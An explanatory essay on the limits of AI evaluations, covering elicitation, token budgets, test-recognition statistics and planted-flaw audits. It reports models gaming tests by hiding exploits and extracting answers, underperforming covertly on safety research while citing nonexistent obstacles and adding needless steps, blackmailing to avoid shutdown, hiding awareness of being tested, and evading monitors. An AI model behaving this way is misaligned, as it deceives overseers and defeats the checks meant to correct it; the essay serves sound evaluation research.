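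An evaluator's own systems can be a security risk too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that an OpenAI model attacked a real website because a test environment from the security firm Irregular, which should have been isolated, could reach the public internet. The commentary recommends that contracts require a record of each test's configuration. An evaluator that discovers a fault months later can then tell the developer which runs were affected.

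## Why a capability test gives a lower bound

However much access evaluators get, they still have to get the model's best performance. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have been held back by something about the test. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary. One successful prompt therefore proves that the model has the capability, but an evaluator can't prove that the model lacks it without ruling out every reasonable prompt that nobody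 has tried.

A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are genuine. A model that finds the answer key can score higher than its capability justifies. The evaluator can overstate or understate capability at each step of elicitation: choosing the tasks, removing refusals, adding tools and a harness (the software through which the model acts), setting a budget, scoring the results and reading the transcripts.

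### Tasks and refusals

A capable model can fail a task because the task is broken, for example if a file is missing or the scorer rejects a correct answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such faults as common enough to be a standard risk. A weak model can pass if its training data included the task or a similar one, or if it can look up the solution online. Private or newly written tasks reduce this problem.

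Tasks can also be too short. Once a model solves all of them, the test can't show how much more it could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses much longer tasks, such as The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack successfully, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

Refusals lower a model's score but don't show whether it could have done the tasks. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, but it solved half the tasks it attempted. Nobody knows how it would have done on the 40 it refused, which may well be the most dangerous. An evaluator can avoid most refusals by testing a version without safeguards, if the developer provides one. Otherwise, the report should at least give the number of results that refusals affected, as OpenAI recommends.

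### Tools and the harness

A model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps a record of earlier steps and controls when to retry or stop. If the harness loses a password that the model found 200 steps earlier, the model may fail a task it could otherwise complete.

The choice of harness can change a model's score a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a wider gap for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% on a similar benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

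Part of the difference can come from how the harness handles a long record. A model can process only so much text at once, so some harnesses replace earlier steps with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks with compaction. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. The request seems sincere, because developers usually don't want their models to score higher on tests for dangerous capabilities.

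Stronger models may gain less from a better harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the OpenHands harness added 13.6 percentage points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score compared with a minimal harness, but only 5.5 points to that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. However, Opus 4.5, which is newer than both, still gained 9.5 points from a change of harness, though on a different benchmark. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the choice of harness no longer affects scores.

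A harness can also make a weak model look strong by giving it help it wouldn't have in real use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit repeated answers to very hard exam questions. The extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. This feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but less so for open-ended scientific advice, which a user may have no quick way to check.

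### The token budget

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and an evaluator has to set a limit on how many a model may use in a test. According to OpenAI's account of the work, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit.

No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have correctly reported that no model finished, and readers might have concluded that no model could.

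A limited token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. The budget therefore affects the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the best models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The measured trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

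AISI sometimes deliberately keeps the token budget low. Without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models succeed so often on its shorter tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that the cap and its simple harness understate what models can do, but accepts this so that it can compare models. This is a sensible way to track progress, but the 2-hour figure would badly mislead a regulator who read it as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

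More tokens don't always help much. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on advanced mathematics problems, but going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points. More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Even when scores level off, that doesn't prove the model has reached its limit, because the researchers used one simple harness and a better one might have raised the scores.

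Single runs are cheap, and the larger expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. But each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

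### Many attempts at the same task

If a model succeeds in a single attempt with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that every attempt fails. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, ten attempts give $1-0.99^{10}$, or about a 10% chance of at least one success. Five hundred attempts give $1-0.99^{500}$, which is over 99%.

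An evaluator who makes ten attempts will therefore probably report that the model never succeeded, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model will almost certainly succeed at least once. The evaluator measures how the model does in a few tries, but the attacker needs only one success.

Ten failures are also weak evidence about the success rate. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will fail all ten about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success.

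At $10 per attempt, a 1% success rate means an average cost of $1,000 per success, which many criminals could afford. An evaluator would have to spend much more, because it can't know in advance which task the model will manage. McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's set of 71 shorter cyber tasks. Five hundred attempts at each would cost about $355,000. AISI ran five attempts per task, which would give only about a 5% chance of seeing any success on a task the model completes 1% of the time. OpenAI suggests considering the expected cost per success as well as the success rate in reports, which would make a low rate harder to dismiss.

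The formula can exaggerate the danger because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 networks, one of which has a flaw that the model always finds, while the model can't break into the other 99. Another 500 attempts on a secure network would then achieve nothing, although an attacker willing to target any company could move on to the next one. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders, unless the attacker can practise on a copy of the system.

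An evaluator can use a fixed number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones, and the better choice depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the tokens across ten attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61% on the hard exam questions. On the mathematics problems, the chance rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts. An evaluator who tries only one approach may miss a capability that the other would have revealed.

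### Scoring when the model cheats

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

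METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

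Scoring cheating as failure may give too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Scoring it as success gives too high a figure, because copying an answer doesn't require the skill the task is meant to measure. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

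The problem has grown quickly. For GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, METR's estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers disqualified successes achieved by cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

Cheating is also evidence of a capability. A model that hides an exploit in its submission to reveal hidden tests has done some hacking, even if it deserves no marks for the programming task. Readers worried about cyberattacks can't learn this from a score of zero, so the evaluator should describe the cheating as well as count it. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the count may not be a fixed property of the model.

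### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators find most of these problems by reading what the model did. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, argue that evaluators of AI agents have to examine the whole sequence of actions, because they can't tell from the final outcome whether the agent took a shortcut.

Transcripts also show whether a bigger token budget might have helped. McFadyen and colleagues ran models without feedback on their answers. About a third of the runs on command-line tasks ended because the model ran out of tokens. None of the HealthBench runs ended this way, because the models had started repeating themselves. A low score on the command-line tasks is therefore much more likely to reflect the budget than a low score on HealthBench is.

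Evaluators use other AI models to search transcripts that run to tens of millions of tokens, and Chen and colleagues warn that these tools need to be evaluated too. Thorough testing is expensive even before anyone reads the results. Evaluating some agents on one benchmark for software exploits cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage fees.

### Experiments with locked capabilities

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much skill a test has missed. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models whose skills they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

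For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell good answers from bad, was less reliable. It could fail when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer, because there were then few or no correct answers to reward.

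The quality of the examples also mattered. Fine-tuning on answers from a mediocre model often left much of the skill hidden. This seriously limits tests of skills beyond those of human experts, because there may be nobody who can write good examples.

Later work has mostly supported the case for fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a single correct example again restored the full performance of models that had been trained to underperform, while better prompting was unreliable. Some models that hadn't been trained to underperform also improved, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do should still report the higher score.

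There is less agreement about methods that do not change the model's weights. A 2025 benchmark called the Elicitation Game found that activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs, failed to recover hidden skills. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes this, reporting that a different form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models. On code, the method worked only in three models specialised in programming. If the result holds up, the method could help evaluators who are allowed to inspect a model but not retrain it.

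All these experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is, because the researchers installed the lock artificially. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into small models from the start of training, they needed two to four times as many examples to undo it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that most research has studied models' behaviour and how to recover their skills, which leaves open how hidden underperformance works inside the model. Fine-tuning is still one of the best tools for evaluators who are allowed to use it.

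### What a usable capability report contains

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold.

OpenAI's playbook lists what a test report should cover, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the main points. The report should say whether the test was meant to compare models or to find the most that one model can do, since a fair comparison often requires a harness that suits none of the models perfectly. When a test is meant to find the most a model can do, a disclosure law could require at least the following. The entries are invented and describe a test with 70 tasks, each run ten times.

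| Item | Example of a usable entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The developer's best coding agent, with compaction and a full set of hacking tools | Blaming the model for the limits of the software around it |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run; average cost $10 | Treating a short test as a thorough one |
| Refusals | Filters off; the model refused in 14 of 700 runs | Confusing unwillingness with inability |
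| Trend with budget | 5% at 2 million tokens, 25% at 25 million, 30% at 50 million | Mistaking a rising score for a ceiling |
| Known elicitation failures | No fine-tuning; 21 cheating runs scored as failures, which would raise the score to 33% if they counted as successes | Overlooking choices that could change the conclusion |

A developer can measure the trend with one set of long runs, without repeating the test at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. If run $i$ first succeeded after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the score at any budget $t$ up to the test's limit is the share of runs for which $\kappa_i\le t$. Plotting that share against $t$ gives the whole curve.

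To check whether a curve is flattening, they also divided the gain from the last doubling of the budget by $\log_{10}2$, or about 0.30, which gives the gain per tenfold increase. In the invented example, the score rose by 5 points in the last doubling, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. The researchers called growth weak only when this figure was below 1, so the 30% is clearly not a ceiling. OpenAI agrees that a report on a test like this should describe the score as a lower bound.

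A developer could probably leave out every item in the table and still comply with the American state laws. Yet most of this information takes almost no effort to provide, since the developer needed it to run the test. Only the details of the most effective elicitation methods may belong in a confidential filing.

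## What a clean test result proves about behaviour

No number of clean tests proves that a model will always behave well, though a single successful break-in proves that it has the skill. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 backup jobs and it never touches a server it should have left alone. The model may be harmless, but it may also misbehave once in 5,000 jobs, or behave well only when it notices that someone is testing it. Statistics can put an upper limit on how often a rare failure happens. But if the model can recognise tests, readers also need to know how often the test would have caught a dangerous model.

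### No failures in 1,000 trials

If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. If customers use the model a million times a day, the result is consistent with up to about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the test hasn't shown that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need three million clean trials, which would cost $30 million at $10 each.

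The bound holds only for situations like those in the test. Evaluators often choose unusually tempting situations, in which case the failure rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Customers may also do things no evaluator thought of, which the bound doesn't cover. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 trials are small variations on ten scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, for which the exact bound is 26%. A report should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

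### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from clean trials by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses on one attempt may produce dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

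Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-2}$. The researchers found that the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it shrinks by a third, from 3 to 2, so it would be about 1.33 for 10,000 prompts and 0.89 for 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would then cause a failure about 13% of the time ($10^{-0.89}\approx0.13$). The evaluator can predict this without having seen a prompt with a risk above 1%.

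In general,

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The researchers estimated the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest prompts in each test.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

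A factor of ten is still the difference between one failure a week and more than one a day. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while popular models answer billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts came from the same mix as the real ones, which is doubtful if attackers adapt. They mostly used log-probabilities, which many outside evaluators can't see. A smaller experiment without them used at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

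For much rarer events, the methods are still experimental. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for the chance that tiny models, with one to four layers, would produce one particular word or word fragment. Methods that searched for a triggering text often found none and so estimated zero for something that does happen. Methods that used the model's internal activations avoided this. One tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider an advantage when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm.

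### The value of a clean result when models recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If it may not, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is dangerous after a clean result. Let $\pi$ be the chance, before any testing, that the model has a dangerous disposition, such as sabotaging work when it expects nobody to notice. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the chance that the test catches a model with that disposition. If the test never raises a false alarm,

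$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, $\pi$ is 5%. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models passes five of them, along with the 950 harmless ones. A model that passes has a 5 in 955 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.5%. If the test catches only 30%, it passes 35 dangerous models, and the chance rises to 35 in 985, or about 3.6%.

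| Detection rate | Chance of danger after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 15% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.25% |

People will disagree about how likely the behaviour was before the test, and nobody can measure that probability. But anyone who knows the test's detection rate can work out how much a clean result should change their own estimate. The detection rate is therefore the most important figure for a developer to disclose, along with the evidence for it.

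Running more tests may not help. Ten independent tests that each catch 30% of dangerous models would together miss only 2.8% of them ($0.7^{10}$), which would reduce a 5% risk to about 0.15%. But if a dangerous model passes because it recognises the test, and all ten tests are equally recognisable, it will pass all ten, and the risk will stay at the 3.6% left after one test. Even a million clean trials in a setting that the model recognises are evidence only of how it behaves in that setting.

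When reading the system card for Claude 4 Opus, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist worried that Anthropic might have observed the same things if the model were deceptive. The blogger strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but said very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the card. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research wrote a post called *SOTA alignment assessments don't strongly update us against misalignment*. If the title is right, the best current assessments belong nearer the top rows of the table than the bottom ones.

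### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones, and all three companies have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher. In a 2025 benchmark described by the research training programme MATS, the best model scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

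Small score differences between models mean little, because the scores depend on the measurement method. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model had produced the real-use transcripts. In one experiment, all the models rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working, so the researchers treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. That limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

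More realistic tests help up to a point. AISI improved its test software until models could no longer reliably tell real work from similar tasks inside the software. When prompted, however, they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use. This is harder to fix because a sabotage test has to include an opportunity for sabotage, and ordinary work seldom offers an obvious one.

Evaluators also can't rely on a model's output to reveal whether it has identified a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only the disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the newer model identified tests less often.

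The trend has continued with OpenAI's models. Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI reported more such signs in the later GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Whether recognition changes what models do

A model that recognises a test lowers the detection rate only if it acts on that recognition. METR tested this by planting fake labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. METR, quoted by Ivanov, says the model was more likely to refuse when a label marked the task as a test of dangerous cyber skills or marked refusal as the desired behaviour. GPT-5 rarely mentioned the label in its final answer.

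Anthropic has studied the question by using activation steering inside the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. Pan compared the results reported in several of the company's system cards.

| Model | Misaligned behaviour in the normal test | With awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

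Opus 4.6 showed less than half as much misbehaviour in the normal test as in the steered one. Even the steered figure may be too low, because steering doesn't remove all awareness of being tested. In one very unrealistic setting, steering only reduced the share of cases in which Opus 4.6 privately recognised the test from 98% to 62%. However, Pan isn't sure how far to trust these methods, and the audits themselves may push models towards bad behaviour.

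Pan also points out that steering can change how models compare. In the normal test, Opus 4.6 looks clearly better than Opus 4.5, with 8% misaligned behaviour against 12%. In the worst results under steering, the two are almost equal, at 17.5% and 18%. A customer choosing between them would want to see both pairs of figures.

She worries less about the small rise in openly expressed awareness than about awareness that models don't express. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In real use inside the company, such signs appeared in only about 0.3% of the model's turns. The two figures use different units, but they suggest that the model rarely mistakes ordinary work for a test. Anthropic didn't publish the equivalent figure for Opus 4.7.

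Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It called the results for Opus 4.7 "moderately concerning" because some of the model's apparent honesty may depend on test-like circumstances, but stressed that deception was still rare. For Opus 4.6, it argued that better tests, interpretability tools and evidence from pilot use meant that evaluation awareness wasn't preventing the company from learning about important problems. This is a reasonable argument for combining methods, but it doesn't establish how often they detect problems. AISI found no attempts to compromise safety research in its own tests of Opus 4.7, but was more cautious about the result because the model might behave differently when the opportunity was real.

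Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may see no harm in an attack. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on, in 29.2% of runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI said awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, but still counted it as a failure to follow instructions. It also reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed problems with staying within authorised limits and describing its work accurately. So tests detect some kinds of misbehaviour at rates well above zero, even in a family of models that often recognises tests.

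### Exercises with a planted flaw

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to build some models with a known flaw and ask testers to identify them without being told which they are. Anthropic researchers took part in such an exercise in 2025. It inspired a similar one by Taylor and colleagues at AISI, who added harmless models designed to arouse suspicion so that the exercise would also reveal false alarms.

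One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd behaviours, such as switching languages. A second team of similar size had 160 person-hours to decide which were which, without retraining the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three harmless models, and the only model it did not flag was deliberately underperforming.

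The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the model they had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five correctly. If a test flags harmless and dangerous models equally often, its result should not change anyone's estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous.

The exercise is too small to give a reliable detection rate, as the researchers acknowledge. A test that catches two dangerous models out of two could have a true detection rate as low as 22%, since a test with that rate would catch both about 5% of the time ($0.22^2\approx0.05$). An evaluator would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that a test catches at least 90% of dangerous models. The calculation is the same as for clean trials, but building 29 dangerous models is expensive.

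Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. A model that came to underperform by accident might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt when testers tried to draw out its abilities. A high detection rate for hidden skills would also be weak evidence that the same team could detect a tendency to sabotage. A developer that discloses a detection rate should therefore also describe the flaw, how it got into the model and how many harmless models the testers wrongly flagged.

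### A model that did less than it could

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Nobody had planted this behaviour. According to the company's account in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

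To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

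The six-point gap fell to five points when the researchers left out runs in which Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 points when they also left out runs whose reasoning showed Astra intending to hide that it was holding back. An evaluator who searched the reasoning for an admission would have missed most of the problem. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only after the researchers also removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt.

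OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically underperforming to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release. Its simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, and the gap grew by half when the model was instructed to be careful. But OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's reasoning. The gap also grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. Running paired tasks on earlier checkpoints could have revealed this growth.

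OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", the news site Transformer reports. This is a rough disclosure that the detection rate for covert sandbagging is low, and few developers have been as clear.

OpenAI's case for Astra rests partly on tests that resemble real work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. This is better evidence than a result from an artificial scenario, because a model is less likely to recognise a realistic task as a test. But the count could have fallen because the monitor missed more. OpenAI says that models like Astra could evade monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to, and that auditors need methods beyond reading that reasoning.

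### Weak experimental design

Some critics think tests for scheming exaggerate the danger. AISI researchers argued in July 2025 that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew unwarranted conclusions. They compared the field to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the idea of talking to apes, misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

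Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the best-known target of such criticism, an Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had repeatedly changed the scenario to remove the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said he wanted to show people what the risk looks like, and that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had made it very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use.

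Their defence holds for the claim that a model can behave this way, because one example is enough to prove it. But one example doesn't show how often the model would do so unprompted. José Orallo of Cambridge University argues that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and why it happens. Ryan Greenblatt and Sören Mindermann, who have worked on such studies, replied that the criticism doesn't apply to all of them. AISI agreed, and singled out a 2024 paper led by Greenblatt for its strong control condition.

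The same faults can make a clean result meaningless. If a model doesn't blackmail anyone in a test, readers need to know whether a model with a tendency to blackmail would have done so in the same scenario. Evaluators can check this by running the test on a model deliberately given that tendency, and can check for false alarms by running it on a harmless model. AISI's researchers now write down their hypotheses about a model before designing the experiment, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

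Mindermann would like machine-learning researchers to get more training in experimental design, but thinks AI changes so quickly that the field will also keep needing faster, less rigorous work. Such work seems adequate for finding new dangers, where a single striking transcript can justify a closer look. A developer that cites a clean result as a reason to release a model should have to support it with a rigorous experiment.

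## Why evaluators may search less hard than an adversary

An outside evaluator may have little to gain from the last few weeks of a rigorous experiment. Evaluators usually get the same pay whether or not they find a dangerous flaw, and outsiders can rarely tell how hard they looked. A criminal who searches the released model keeps whatever he gains from a flaw, so he may search for much longer. A developer could therefore disclose everything it knows, give an evaluator generous access and still release a model with a flaw that an attacker finds first.

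The argument depends on all of these conditions. If searching took little time or money, evaluators would do it thoroughly anyway. If a regulator could observe how hard evaluators searched, it could require them to search harder. If evaluators gained as much from a discovery as attackers do, nobody would have to supervise them.

### How long it pays to search

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and $x$ weeks of search find it with probability $1-e^{-x/10}$. The first week gives a 9.5% chance of success. Each further week adds a little less, because the flaw may already have turned up. If a week costs 1 and the finder gains $V$, a searcher who plans to spend $x$ weeks expects to gain

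$$V\left(1-e^{-x/10}\right)-x$$

Another week is worthwhile as long as it adds more to the expected gain than it costs. The searcher therefore stops when $\frac{V}{10}e^{-x/10}=1$, which gives

$$x=10\ln\frac{V}{10}$$

At that point the chance of having found the flaw is $1-10/V$. An adversary with $V=100$ searches for 23 weeks and has a 90% chance of finding the flaw, while an evaluator with $V=15$ searches for four weeks and has a 33% chance. Anyone with a $V$ of 10 or less doesn't search.

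$V$ includes everything the finder gains from finding the flaw, such as money, reputation and the satisfaction of preventing harm. It doesn't include a flat fee, because evaluators get that whether or not they find the flaw, so doubling the fee makes the contract more attractive but doesn't lengthen the search.

If the adversary's chance of finding the flaw doesn't depend on what the evaluator tried, there is a 60% chance ($0.67\times0.9$) that the evaluator misses it and the adversary finds it. A second adversary with the same motive raises that to 66%.

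The evaluator in the example wants four weeks, the minimum that the evaluators' voluntary standard describes as often necessary. A four-day search, the length of time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra, would find the flaw in the example only 8% of the time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Even a two-week search would find the flaw only 18% of the time, whereas an attacker can keep searching for as long as the AI model is available. For many evaluators, the deadline may therefore matter more than a weak motive, and better incentives would achieve little until they have more time.

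### One neutral investigator or two partisans

Courts rely on lawyers who each argue one side, even though trials are meant to find the truth. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an explanation based on incentives, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out and extends it.

A decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. A is the right choice if evidence turns up only for A, and B is the right choice if it turns up only for B. If evidence turns up for both or for neither, the decision-maker keeps the status quo. Effort and evidence are hard to verify afterwards, so a contract can't reward them directly and has to base pay on the decision.

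Suppose searching for evidence on one side costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator earns a bonus if the decision moves away from the status quo. Searching one side gives her a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides raises this only to 48%, because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The second search adds eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 12.5 to justify it ($1/0.08$). At that bonus, the decision-maker pays 6 on average ($0.48 \times 12.5$) for two searches that cost 2 in total.

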